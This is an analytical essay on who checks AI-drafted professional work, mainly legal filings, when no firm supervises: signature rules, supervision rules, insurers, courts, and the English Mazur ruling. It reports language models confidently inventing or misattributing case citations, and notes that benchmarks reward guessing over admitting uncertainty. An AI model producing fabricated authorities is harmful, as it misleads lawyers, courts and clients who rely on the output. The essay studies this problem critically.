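# When no firm supervises professional work produced with AI

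## Who checks professional work, and who answers for it

Lawyers, accountants and doctors sell judgement that most of their clients cannot assess. Each profession therefore has checks on individual practitioners, many of which depend on a firm: a senior colleague reads the work, rules make managers answerable for it, and an insurer prices the risk that it is wrong. Generative AI, software that writes text on request, now lets one person produce work that once took a supervised team, and lets a company sell such work with hardly any professionals on its staff. Regulators, courts and insurers must work out which checks still operate in those settings and what could replace the others.

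Suppose an AI model drafts a brief, the written argument a lawyer files with a court, and cites a case that does not exist. In a firm of some size, an associate (a salaried junior lawyer) prompts the model and tidies the draft, then a partner reads and signs it, so two people have a chance to notice the error. The firm's general counsel, the lawyer who advises the firm itself, has probably written a policy on which AI tools the associate may use. The general counsel also has a reason to make sure the others check the draft, because any complaint from the judge will reach him or her. In a one-person office, the same lawyer prompts the model and tidies, reads and signs the draft, so nobody else has a chance to catch the error.

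Five checks apply to a document like this: the author's own duty, a colleague's review, the manager's duty to supervise, the insurer, and the outside regulator or court.

### The author's own duty

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires whoever signs a brief to check it before filing. The signature certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) recounts how the standard has changed. Under the 1938 rule, courts asked only whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith, and they rarely imposed sanctions over the next forty years. In 1983 the Supreme Court introduced an objective test of reasonableness and made sanctions mandatory. Critics complained that this discouraged novel arguments, so the 1993 version kept the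 objective test but made sanctions optional, limited them to what deters repetition, and gave an accused party 21 days to withdraw the filing and avoid sanctions.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court applied Rule 11 to lawyers who had submitted nine non-existent cases from ChatGPT and kept defending them after others had raised doubts. The court reasoned that an invented opinion is not "existing law", and many federal judges have since found a breach even where the lawyer meant no deceit. But some federal appeals courts require something close to bad faith when the judge rather than the opponent raises the matter, as usually happens with invented cases. In part of the country, then, whether the lawyer looked the case up may not settle whether the court can punish. Rodriguez wants an amendment that would apply the objective test everywhere.

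Professionals who pay for a specialist tool still have a duty to check its output. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), a lawyer said the fake case he cited had come from Lexis+ AI, a product of an established legal publisher, and the court said good faith was no excuse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries.

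State courts have begun to make signers answer for the citations in a filing. Under the Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, in effect since 15 June 2026, a signer represents that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Texas proposed a similar rule in its *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), which it expected to take effect on 1 October. Signers would represent that they have verified the filing's accuracy, including that its citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". Both texts apply the qualifier "to the best of the signer's knowledge" to the merits of the argument but not to the citations. Under that wording, a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case has made a false statement to the court, even if the lawyer sincerely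 believed the case was real.

English judges reached much the same position without a new rule. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives database of judgments. The duty covers advice to clients as well as court papers, so it is wider than Rule 11. It also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the research without AI.

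The signer's personal duty to check the work predates AI. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), Justice Scalia wrote that a signer cannot leave it to a trusted subordinate or partner to decide that a paper is sound, because the signature means that the signer "personally has applied his own judgment". The Court also held that judges could punish only the signer, not the firm. A 1993 rule change made firms ordinarily share responsibility but kept the signer's personal duty. Justice Marshall had argued in dissent that punishing the firm was consistent with that duty, since a lawyer may take more care knowing that the firm will also be punished for a lapse.

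### Colleagues and managers

Colleagues also review work before it goes out, and in law this is mostly custom. Rule 11 requires one signature but no second reader. Lucian Pera, a legal-ethics specialist in Memphis, recalls in the ABA Journal's *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* that early in his career he worked for a lawyer who checked associates' work by pulling every cited case from the library shelves. Pera does not go that far himself, but he adds, "It's my responsibility if I don't." At this stage, the partner decides what penalty an associate faces for a bad draft.

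For auditors, the same habit is a requirement. Under *AS 1220*, a standard set by the PCAOB, the US regulator for audits of listed companies, a firm needs a second reviewer's approval before it issues an audit report. According to PCAOB guidance, the reviewer should question the partner in charge and read the team's working papers. Hospitals check doctors in two ways. Before a doctor can treat patients there, the hospital examines the doctor's licence, training and record, which is called credentialing. Afterwards, committees of fellow doctors review troubling cases, which is called peer review. A doctor who fails either can lose the right to practise in that hospital. Because credentialing checks the doctor rather than each treatment, colleagues may review a particular treatment only after the patient has received it.

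A manager's supervisory duty concerns the arrangements around the work. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, partners and managing lawyers must make reasonable efforts to see that everyone in the firm keeps to the professional rules. They have to act beforehand, through training, policies and spot checks, and a disciplinary body can hold them to account even if they never saw the document in question. In *Ayinde*, the High Court judges similarly told managing partners and heads of chambers (the shared offices from which English barristers work) to put practical measures in place, and warned that the court would ask at future hearings of this kind whether they had.

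The person who supervises professional work is often also the one who signs it. In *Smith v. Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case described in the ABA Journal, a lawyer filed a brief citing fictitious cases and blamed an associate and two recent graduates who had worked on it. The judge accepted that he was sorry but ordered him to pay $2,000.

### Insurers, regulators and courts

Professional liability insurance pays when negligent work causes a client loss. Before granting cover, the insurer can ask how the practice checks its work and set the premium accordingly. After a claim, it can pay, dispute the claim, raise the premium or decline to renew. It can also write an AI exclusion into the policy, which removes cover for losses connected with AI. But a claim reaches the insurer only if the client can establish one, which is hard. Nicole Hyland, a New York ethics lawyer, told the ABA Journal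 that a client suing for malpractice must prove that they would have won the case if the firm had not been negligent. A client with a weak case can therefore receive a brief full of invented law and have no viable claim, so insurers see an unrepresentative sample of the errors.

Regulators control entry to a profession through licensing, but otherwise they and the courts act mostly after something has gone wrong. In the federal cases that Rodriguez collected, fines on lawyers ran from $250 to $7,500, and orders to pay the other side's costs reached $85,567.75. Judges also struck out briefs, removed lawyers from cases, ordered training and made lawyers report themselves to the bar. English courts have a wider range of responses, from public criticism, costs orders and referral to the regulator up to contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The High Court thinks criticism alone will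 seldom be enough.

A court can act on a bad citation only after someone spots it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that when filers do not check their citations, the job passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. Courts agree that these people are badly placed to do it. Opposing lawyers also have poor incentives to check. In federal court, an opponent who finds a fake case and notifies the other side cannot recover costs under Rule 11 if that side withdraws the filing within 21 days. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), discussed in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a California appeal court declined to award sanctions payable to opposing lawyers because they had not alerted it to the fabrications.

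Sanctions could be deterring a fair number of lawyers even as the number of cases rises, because AI use has grown too. Rodriguez, however, takes the rise as a sign that sanctions do not deter. One public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods), 1,264 of them from 2026. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that in a sample of 1,600 federal complaints, the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-written rose from about 1 percent in 2023 to about 18 percent in 2026.

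This applies only to documents that somebody files. No opponent or judge is waiting to examine a contract, a will or a letter of tax advice. The first person with a reason to challenge a will may not read it until after the client has died.

### How a model invents a case, and why readers miss it

A language model learns from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which, and it composes a citation much as it composes any other phrase. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why errors would follow even if the training text were flawless. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model learns to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but strangers' birthdays follow no pattern it could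 learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision seem to be the same sort of fact. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most of the tests that developers compete on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing.

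The result seldom looks like nonsense. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in survey papers about AI, found real acronyms and real venues joined to authors and titles that did not belong with them, though it allows that human slips could explain some of these. Liu and colleagues give a legal example. The reference 995 F.2d 348 exists, but a model attached it to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas", and the case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

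How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 percent were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 percent with the best version of mid-2024, and 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. At least one newer model did far better on a different task. When *NitiBench+* (2026) tested models on Thai law from memory, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one statute section out of 4,940, while the weaker GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent of those it cited. Statute sections are probably easier than case citations, since a code is a short list that many texts repeat. A real citation can also be wrong if the quotation is altered, the page is mistaken or the holding is misstated. A database lookup will catch a case that does not exist, but a person or a program has to read the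 opinion to find that it does not support the argument.

Partners have always read selectively, looking for signs of trouble. A clumsy paragraph or a half-finished citation showed them where the junior had been unsure. AI drafts lack those signs. The references AI invents are correctly formatted, fit the context and are nearly impossible to tell from real ones without looking them up, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the same thing has happened to scientific manuscripts, where a rough draft used to hint at how much work lay behind it.

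In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The study does not establish cause, its AI detector is imperfect, and its data stop in mid-2024. Applying the finding to legal briefs is a guess, though a reasonable one. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told the ABA Journal that a lawyer generally cannot tell from looking at a brief whether AI was used to produce it.

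### Without the firm

The table compares a firm with a solo practitioner (a professional who practises alone) and a platform (a company that delivers professional work mainly through software).

| Check | Firm | Solo practitioner | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own duty (before) | Remains, on the signer | Remains, and carries most of the weight | Shifts to the customer, or to the few professionals who sign |
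| Colleague's review (before) | Customary in law, compulsory in listed-company audits | Vanishes unless the practitioner arranges it | Vanishes, or software takes its place |
| Supervisory duty (before, with discipline after) | Falls on partners and managers | Covers assistants only | Vanishes if no licensed professional manages the work |
| Insurer (before and after) | Usual | Weakens where cover is optional | Depends on what the company buys |
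| Regulator or court (mostly after) | Remains | Remains | Weakens: reaches the signer more easily than the company |

The written rules hardly change for a solo lawyer. Rule 11 applies in full, and the bar can still impose discipline. But a solo lawyer has no colleagues in a firm who might read a brief before the judge does. The duty to supervise still covers a paralegal or part-time assistant, but it adds no check on the lawyer's own drafts, because there is no separate manager to review them. Most US states let lawyers practise without liability insurance. For those who buy it, the application form may be the only time an outsider asks how they check their work. A solo lawyer can pay a freelance colleague to read a draft, or can run the draft through a citation checker. Either takes time or money, and Liu and colleagues note that lawyers already give judges lack of time as an excuse for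 unchecked AI citations.

When a platform produces a legal filing, whoever signs it has the duty to verify it. If the company employs a lawyer to sign each filing, that lawyer is personally responsible for every one, however many there are. If the customer files a document the software produced, the customer is the signer. *From Process to Evidence* explains that New York's signature rule applies to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers. The Florida Supreme Court wrote its new rule to do the same. People without lawyers usually have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that a model can make up a case, so they are the least able to carry out this duty.

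The company behind the software is harder to hold accountable than a lawyer. A bar authority can discipline the lawyers it has licensed, but a state has to rely on consumer law or the ban on unlicensed legal practice to act against a company that holds no licence. A few jurisdictions license alternative business structures, which are law firms that non-lawyers may own in whole or part, and a platform with such a licence is regulated. Elsewhere, the duty to supervise falls on lawyers who manage other people's work, and a platform may have no such lawyers.

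## What legal supervision rules ask when AI does the drafting

The American Bar Association (ABA) splits the supervisory duty between two model rules. Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers lawyers who use help from nonlawyers. The ABA wrote both long before generative AI existed. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 5.1 Responsibilities of Partners, Managers, and Supervisory Lawyers* (2006) is a state version that follows the model closely.

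### Rule 5.1 and the lawyer with nobody to supervise

Paragraph (a) requires partners and lawyers with similar authority to make reasonable efforts to see that the firm has measures giving reasonable assurance that all its lawyers follow the professional rules. Examples in the official comments include procedures to detect conflicts of interest, track deadlines, account for clients' money and make sure that inexperienced lawyers are properly supervised. Informal supervision and periodic review are ordinarily enough in a small firm of experienced lawyers, but a large firm may need more.

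Under paragraph (b), a lawyer with direct authority over another lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the other lawyer follows the rules. Whether a lawyer has that authority is a question of fact, but the partner in charge of a case ordinarily has it over the other lawyers working on it.

Paragraph (c) makes a lawyer responsible for someone else's violation only if the lawyer ordered or knowingly approved the conduct, or was a manager or direct supervisor who knew about it in time to avoid or limit the damage and failed to act. A supervisor who did not know about the conduct is not responsible for the colleague's violation, but may still have breached paragraph (b) by supervising badly.

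Suppose an associate files an AI-drafted brief with a fabricated citation. If the firm had no policy on AI and had trained nobody to check its output, the managing partners may have breached (a). If the partner on the case knew that the associate did research with a chatbot and never asked how he checked it, the relevant paragraph is (b). Paragraph (c) applies only if a partner learned that the case was fake and let the brief stand. It therefore doesn't cover a partner who never opened the draft, and without (b) partners would have a reason not to read drafts.

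The model rules count a sole proprietorship as a firm, so paragraph (a) formally covers a solo practitioner, and a deadline calendar is as useful to one lawyer as to fifty. But the paragraph then requires solo practitioners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that they themselves follow the rules, which the other rules already require. Paragraphs (b) and (c) don't apply to a lawyer working alone, because each requires a second lawyer.

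The comment on small firms is also dated. It allows less supervision in firms with fewer lawyers, which made sense when a small firm could produce only a little work. One lawyer with an AI model can now produce far more drafts than the comment was probably written to cover.

### Whether Rule 5.3 reaches software

Rule 5.3 repeats the three duties for nonlawyers whom a lawyer employs, retains or works with. It matters more to a solo practitioner, who may well have a paralegal. It is less clear whether the rule also covers software that the paralegal or the lawyer uses.

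The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015) seems to refer to human beings, since it requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that "the person's conduct" is compatible with the lawyer's obligations. But in 2012 the ABA changed the last word of the rule's title from "assistants" to "assistance" and added comments on outside services. The examples in the Massachusetts version include a company that builds a document database and an internet service that stores client files, and an AI product from an outside supplier looks much like these. According to another comment, supervision should take into account that nonlawyers have no legal training and face no professional discipline, which is also true of a language model.

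For outside services, the comments to Rule 5.3 tell lawyers to consider the provider's education, experience and reputation, the nature of the service and the terms protecting client information. These are sensible questions to ask before buying a product, but a lawyer could get good answers to all of them from an established legal publisher and still receive a fake case, as the lawyer in *Flowz Digital* said he had. If AI is treated as an outside service, Rule 5.3 covers the supplier but does little to help check any one draft.

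The ABA's ethics committee applied the existing rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The committee said that managers should set clear policies on permitted uses, and that supervisors should train lawyers and staff and make reasonable efforts to see that they comply. For outside products, it applied its earlier advice on vendors, such as looking into their security and reliability. For the output, it relied mainly on Rule 1.1, the duty of competence, and said that the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and most of its supervision section does not apply to a solo lawyer without staff.

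### What California would add

California has gone further towards writing AI into its rules. In August 2025 its Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider moving its 2023 AI guidance into the comments that accompany the rules. The court also asked the bar to consider agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little or no human involvement. The bar's ethics committee approved a first draft on 13 March 2026, revised it in June, and took comments on the revision until 6 August. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers six rules, and four of its additions apply in full to a lawyer who works alone.

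| Rule | What the June draft would add | Effect on a solo lawyer without staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Exercise professional judgement over "all aspects" of using AI; verify authorities cited to clients and other parties | Full |
| 1.4 Communication | Keep assessing whether the client needs to know about the use of AI | Full |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | Treat exposing client information to an AI tool as revealing it, if that creates a substantial risk of improper use | Full |
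| 3.3 Candour to the court | Verify that no cited authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Full |
| 5.1 Managers | Make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI | Almost none |
| 5.3 Nonlawyer assistants | Instruct and supervise assistants in their use of technology | None |

The addition to Rule 1.1 may matter most outside court, because it would require a lawyer to check the authorities cited in a letter of advice, which no judge or opponent is likely to read. The additions to Rules 5.1 and 5.3 are short, and COPRAC left them unchanged between drafts. Neither treats software as something to supervise. The addition to Rule 5.3 covers human assistants who use AI, and California's title for the rule still uses the word "assistants".

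COPRAC addressed the software in a footnote to the State Bar's updated AI guidance. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) submitted that guidance to the bar's board in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, and the board approved it in May. The footnote says that the duty of competence "requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents", and that "supervise" has its ordinary meaning unless the guidance refers specifically to Rules 5.1 to 5.3. A California lawyer must therefore supervise an AI agent as part of the lawyer's own duty of competence. This closes a gap in the wording for solo practitioners, who owe that duty in full, but it leaves them supervising work that they commissioned, will sign and have good reason to want finished.

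Mohebbi and Brewer explain that the amendments would change only the comments, and that under California's Rule 1.0 the comments guide interpretation and are not themselves a basis for discipline. A lawyer could still be disciplined under the rule that a comment explains. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *California Ethics Panel Turns Up the Heat on Artificial Intelligence* overstates the amendments by describing them as carrying disciplinary authority. The state Supreme Court would also have to adopt the changes. *Commit or Abstain?*, which cites events from October 2026, still lists the candour amendment as a proposal.

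### The missing word "agentic"

The Supreme Court asked about agentic AI, but the proposed comments don't mention it. Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, calls the omission deliberate and a mistake. His example is an agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. A lawyer who checks only the finished document may miss errors in the earlier steps, but retracing every step would cancel out the time the agent saved. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight, and what adequate supervision means for something that works faster than people do. He works for Steno, which sells technology to lawyers, so he has an interest in lighter checking, but the problem he describes is real.

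His article quotes the March wording of the competence comment, which required a lawyer to review and verify "any output" used for a client. COPRAC had already replaced that wording in June with a requirement to exercise judgement over "all aspects" of the use. The change does not help his argument much. Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, supports the draft overall but warns that "all aspects", read literally, could require lawyers to reconstruct hidden computations that they cannot inspect. Morris would limit the duty to material aspects and let the amount of review depend on how autonomous the system is, how traceable its sources are and how much harm an error could do.

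COPRAC's closest thing to a reply is the guidance it had sent to the board in May. The section on agentic AI follows the principle that more autonomy requires more oversight. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own, and a lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court. Lawyers should also reassess a system from time to time, because updates can change how it behaves. Mohebbi and Brewer report that COPRAC considers comments and guidance sufficient until AI raises issues that the existing rules do not adequately address.

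This answers part of the criticism by giving lawyers some firm prohibitions on what an agent may do unattended. But it leaves open how many of the agent's intermediate steps a lawyer must look at, and a busy solo practitioner is the most likely to look at none.

Florida's signature rule and the one proposed in Texas avoid the problem with Rule 5.1 because they bind the signer whether or not there is a firm. California's legislature was considering a similar rule. According to Morris, Senate Bill 574 would require lawyers to personally read and verify the authorities they cite in court, and would forbid them to delegate the practice of law to generative AI. By 6 August 2026 it had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and was waiting in an Assembly committee. A signature rule still relies on solo lawyers to check their own work.

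### Mazur and the English test for delegation

A recent English dispute unrelated to AI produced a much fuller account of what supervision is. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may carry on "the conduct of litigation", which covers formal steps such as issuing a claim, and anyone else who does so commits a crime. Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, who had no lawyer, challenged a costs bill, arguing that an unauthorised employee of a law firm had handled the litigation.

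In September 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under a solicitor's supervision. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, had argued for this distinction. The ruling threatened a very common way of working, since firms had long relied on unauthorised staff to run routine cases.

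On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal, in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), rejected the distinction. It held that "the conduct of litigation" means the tasks, and that to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and take responsibility for them. A solicitor who delegates a task and keeps responsibility for it is therefore the person carrying on the litigation, and the employee who performs it commits no offence. The solicitor must still properly direct, manage, supervise and control the work. The degree of supervision required depends on the task, as some steps need approval beforehand, while for routine work regular meetings and checks on a sample of the employee's work may be enough.

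The argument about prior approval is relevant to AI. Miller and Nelson (2026), in *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, recount that the Law Society at first wanted an authorised person to perform every act of litigation or approve it in advance. It later agreed with the SRA that some steps could go ahead without prior approval. Miller and Nelson, who acted for the winning side, saw this as a decisive concession, because if an employee can start a claim without sign-off and commit no crime, the only explanation is that the solicitor remains responsible for a step he or she has not seen.

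Bad supervision does not by itself make delegation a crime. The Law Society had read the ruling as saying that it did, and the court amended its text in April to exclude that reading, according to Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application*. Whether supervision is adequate is a matter for regulators. According to Lady Justice Andrews, an offence is still possible where the employee is not in reality acting for an authorised person.

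The offence is also unlikely to cover much of what lawyers ask AI to draft. The parties to the appeal effectively agreed that legal advice, letters to the other side, evidence gathering and work before a claim begins are unlikely to count as the conduct of litigation. For that work, solicitors' duties come from the SRA's codes of conduct.

### The regulator's guidance and its warning

The SRA (2026) published revised guidance, *Effective supervision*, on 12 June, after the appeal. Under the guidance, a firm should match supervision to the risk of the work, the experience of the person doing it and the supervisor's available time. Supervisors should see a meaningful sample of a person's work, including files the person has not asked them to look at. Firms should be able to show what arrangements they chose and why.

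One of its fictional case studies closely resembles the problem software poses. A firm builds a detailed template for advising buyers on one developer's leases, and six paralegals fill it in. The developer changes its standard lease, but nobody updates the template, so this automated process repeats the same error across many clients for more than five years. The partner in charge never sampled the outgoing letters, though comparing a few with the leases would have exposed the error. The disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000.

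In another example, a solicitor with a full caseload looks at the work of ten paralegals every few months, which the SRA would not accept as effective supervision. It probably would not accept a solicitor checking an AI system's output that rarely either.

In its guidance, the SRA says providers should arrange for experienced people to supervise their legal services, "other than freelancers and sole practitioners with no staff", an exception that Rule 5.1 only implies. In two paragraphs on AI, it says firms and solicitors should consider what effective supervision of AI-generated work looks like in practice, have a person review the output, and keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. Those paragraphs do not specify how much of the output to sample, or who should review it when the author works alone.

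The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) issued a formal warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on 17 August. According to the Law Society Gazette, the SRA had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The SRA points out that AI has no separate legal personality, so solicitors stay accountable for their work however they prepared it. A supervisor may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. The firm must also have its own systems to manage the risk, a duty that American model rules place on individual managers. Solicitors who ignore the notice risk discipline, but the duties it lists already existed.

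### When the delegate is software

In late 2025, before the Mazur appeal, the Law Society said that the legitimacy of using AI to make key litigation decisions "remains unresolved", as Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur* reported. The appeal was about employees, and the ruling did not resolve the question about AI.

One answer is that the question is mistaken, because software cannot be a delegate and a solicitor who uses it is only using a tool. The founder of Garfield, a regulated firm that pursues small debts with AI, argued in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* that software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. He added that a solicitor checked every document. The SRA's remark about legal personality fits this view.

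That works while the solicitor is really in charge. Akber Datoo, a Law Society council member who runs a legal technology business, describes a system that chooses the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers the filing, with only nominal review by a solicitor. He asks whether that solicitor is conducting the litigation or merely absorbing the blame for it, and compares the role to a fuse. His doubt seems justified under the Court of Appeal's definition, by which carrying on litigation means directing and controlling it as well as taking responsibility for it. This solicitor only takes responsibility. If nobody directs the litigation, there is no obvious offender under the Act, since software cannot commit a crime.

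In practice, some of the test's four parts are easier to apply to software than others. Control is the easiest, because a firm can block a program from filing anything until a solicitor approves, more reliably than it can block an employee. Direction can be written instructions. The SRA accepts a standard process as long as non-standard issues go to the supervisor, so somebody has to make sure that the software recognises those issues. Management includes making sure that staff are competent and up to date. The natural equivalent for software is testing a tool before use and after each update.

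Supervision is the hardest requirement to apply to AI drafting. The SRA's guidance says it should always include some direct discussion between supervisor and supervisee, and that staff should raise problems early and say when they need help. A solicitor can question a chatbot about its draft, but the reply is also generated text that needs checking.

Sampling can also miss false citations. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, 1.23 percent, a supervisor who checks 20 citations has only about a 22 percent chance of finding a false one, if errors occur at random. At GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57 percent, the chance is about 74 percent. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the unchecked citations are genuine, and a court will punish a single fake. Under the SRA's warning notice, sampling is not enough for authorities in court papers anyway, because solicitors should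 be assured that all of them are genuine.

*Mazur* is less helpful to a platform with no authorised lawyer. The Court of Appeal distinguished two earlier cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*, in which unauthorised people had acted for someone who had no lawyer. People may conduct their own litigation, but they have no right to delegate it to an unauthorised third party. A company may commit an offence if it assumes responsibility for the formal steps, but not if it only performs mechanical tasks. A customer who takes a draft from a website and files it herself is probably still conducting her own litigation. If the company issues and serves the claim for her, its position looks much riskier, and it has no solicitor who could take responsibility for the work.

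### Are the existing duties enough?

The argument for leaving the rules alone is that they already settle who is responsible for AI work. Morris thinks a rule based on a definition of today's technology would soon be out of date, whereas duties of competence, candour and supervision will last. The record so far supports him on responsibility. Judges in *Mata* and *Ayinde* did not need an AI rule to find that lawyers had failed in their duties, and a solo lawyer who cites a fake case in a filing breaches those duties just as a partner in a large firm would.

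But a supervisory duty is meant to work earlier, by requiring someone other than the author to act before the document leaves the office. Here the rules do assume a firm. The California draft calls for managers to write policies, Rule 5.3 calls for lawyers to instruct assistants, and the SRA exempts practitioners who have no staff. Even Morris's remedy assumes a firm. Managers or a governance body would vet the supplier and monitor the system. Individual lawyers could then rely on tools their firm had approved, unless they saw warning signs, but a solo practitioner would be relying on his or her own approval.

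The objection is strongest against the claim that nothing is missing. It is weaker as an argument for a special AI rule, because a solo practice lacks a second person and a comment about agentic systems would not provide one. English rules already contain a possible model. Under the SRA's authorisation rules, a lawyer with at least three years' practice must supervise a firm's regulated work, and the firm may bring that lawyer in from outside. The supervision guidance suggests putting such an arrangement in writing and covering its effect on insurance. A regulator could require solo practitioners to buy some outside review on the same terms, perhaps only for high-risk work, though they might pass the cost on to clients who have few alternatives.

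## Why duties on firms should help, and the record before AI

Requiring solo practitioners to buy outside review would be worth the cost only if how a practice is organised affects how many errors remain in the work it sends out. Lawyers debated whether it does long before generative AI, mostly while arguing over firm-level regulation, meaning rules, licences or discipline that apply to the firm itself as well as to its members.

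### Errors with no single culprit

Ted Schneyer, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argued in *Professional Discipline for Law Firms* (1991) that regulators should be able to discipline a firm. He started from incidents in which it was hard to say which lawyer was at fault. In one, the Chicago office of Kirkland & Ellis was suing uranium suppliers on behalf of Westinghouse while the Washington office was collecting confidential information from some of those suppliers for a different client. A court removed the firm from the lawsuit. Schneyer thought the lack of a good system for spotting conflicts was probably more to blame than the ethics of the lawyers involved.

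Discipline aimed at individuals handles such cases badly. Lawyers work in teams, and each has a reason to blame the others. In one case, the Illinois disciplinary agency reportedly refused to investigate a misleading document until the complainant found out which lawyers in the firm were responsible, and the matter went no further. A tribunal may also hesitate to punish one lawyer for something that colleagues would have done in the same position. But Schneyer most emphasised a firm's "ethical infrastructure", his term for the organisation, policies and procedures that cut across individual lawyers and tasks. Sometimes no partner takes responsibility for this infrastructure because the responsibility is shared among them all.

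The US Securities and Exchange Commission had already acted on a similar view. In 1979 it brought proceedings against an Ohio law firm after a client's disclosure documents left out self-dealing by the client's owners. The lawyer who prepared the documents said he hadn't known about the self-dealing, though other partners had. According to Schneyer's *On Further Reflection*, the Commission concentrated on the firm's lack of procedures for gathering what its lawyers knew, and the firm agreed to adopt some.

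A fabricated citation only partly fits this theory, because the signature on the brief identifies someone to blame. But the firm may have made the error more likely by choosing an unreliable model, budgeting no time for checking, or leaving everyone to assume that someone else would look up the cases.

### Gatekeepers and home-made controls

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who did not commit misconduct but might have prevented it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A gatekeeper can stop the misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as when an auditor declines to approve false accounts, whereas a whistleblower has to persuade somebody else to act. Liability gives the gatekeeper a reason to check for misconduct before agreeing to cooperate.

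Gatekeeping works only if the gatekeeper can detect the problem with reasonable effort and the person being checked can't avoid the check by going elsewhere. A partner who must approve an associate's brief meets both conditions, although the partner also shares in the fee and may want the work finished. A solo practitioner can file without anyone's approval. An insurer can refuse to cover the practitioner, but it doesn't see the brief.

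Management-based regulation requires firms to build such gates themselves. The regulator sets broad goals, and each firm plans and runs its own controls to meet them. For instance, the regulator might require every practice to have a reliable way to confirm that cited cases exist, but let the practice decide whether a colleague, a paralegal or a program does the checking. This approach depends on firms being honest about their controls, since the regulator cannot inspect all of them.

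### The case against duties on firms

One objection is that shared responsibility makes individuals less careful. The American Bar Association's Ethics 2000 Commission, which was revising the model rules, at first proposed extending the supervisory duty in Rule 5.1 to firms. It dropped the proposal in June 2001, by a vote of six to five, because it thought rules work best when they address individual lawyers, according to Emanuel in *ABA Commission Rejects Law Firm Discipline*. Most disciplinary prosecutors also opposed it. They argued that states license individuals, who should answer for their own conduct, according to McShea (2001) in *Revisiting Law Firm Discipline*.

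Elizabeth Chambliss, another law professor, replied that a duty on firms would add to partners' duties, not replace them. She also thought it odd to worry that prosecutors would go easier on individual partners, since prosecutors had hardly ever pursued partners for poor supervision. She seems right about prosecutors, but colleagues may still take less care when they rely on each other. An associate who expects a partner to read the draft may check it less carefully, and the partner may skim it because the associate is usually reliable.

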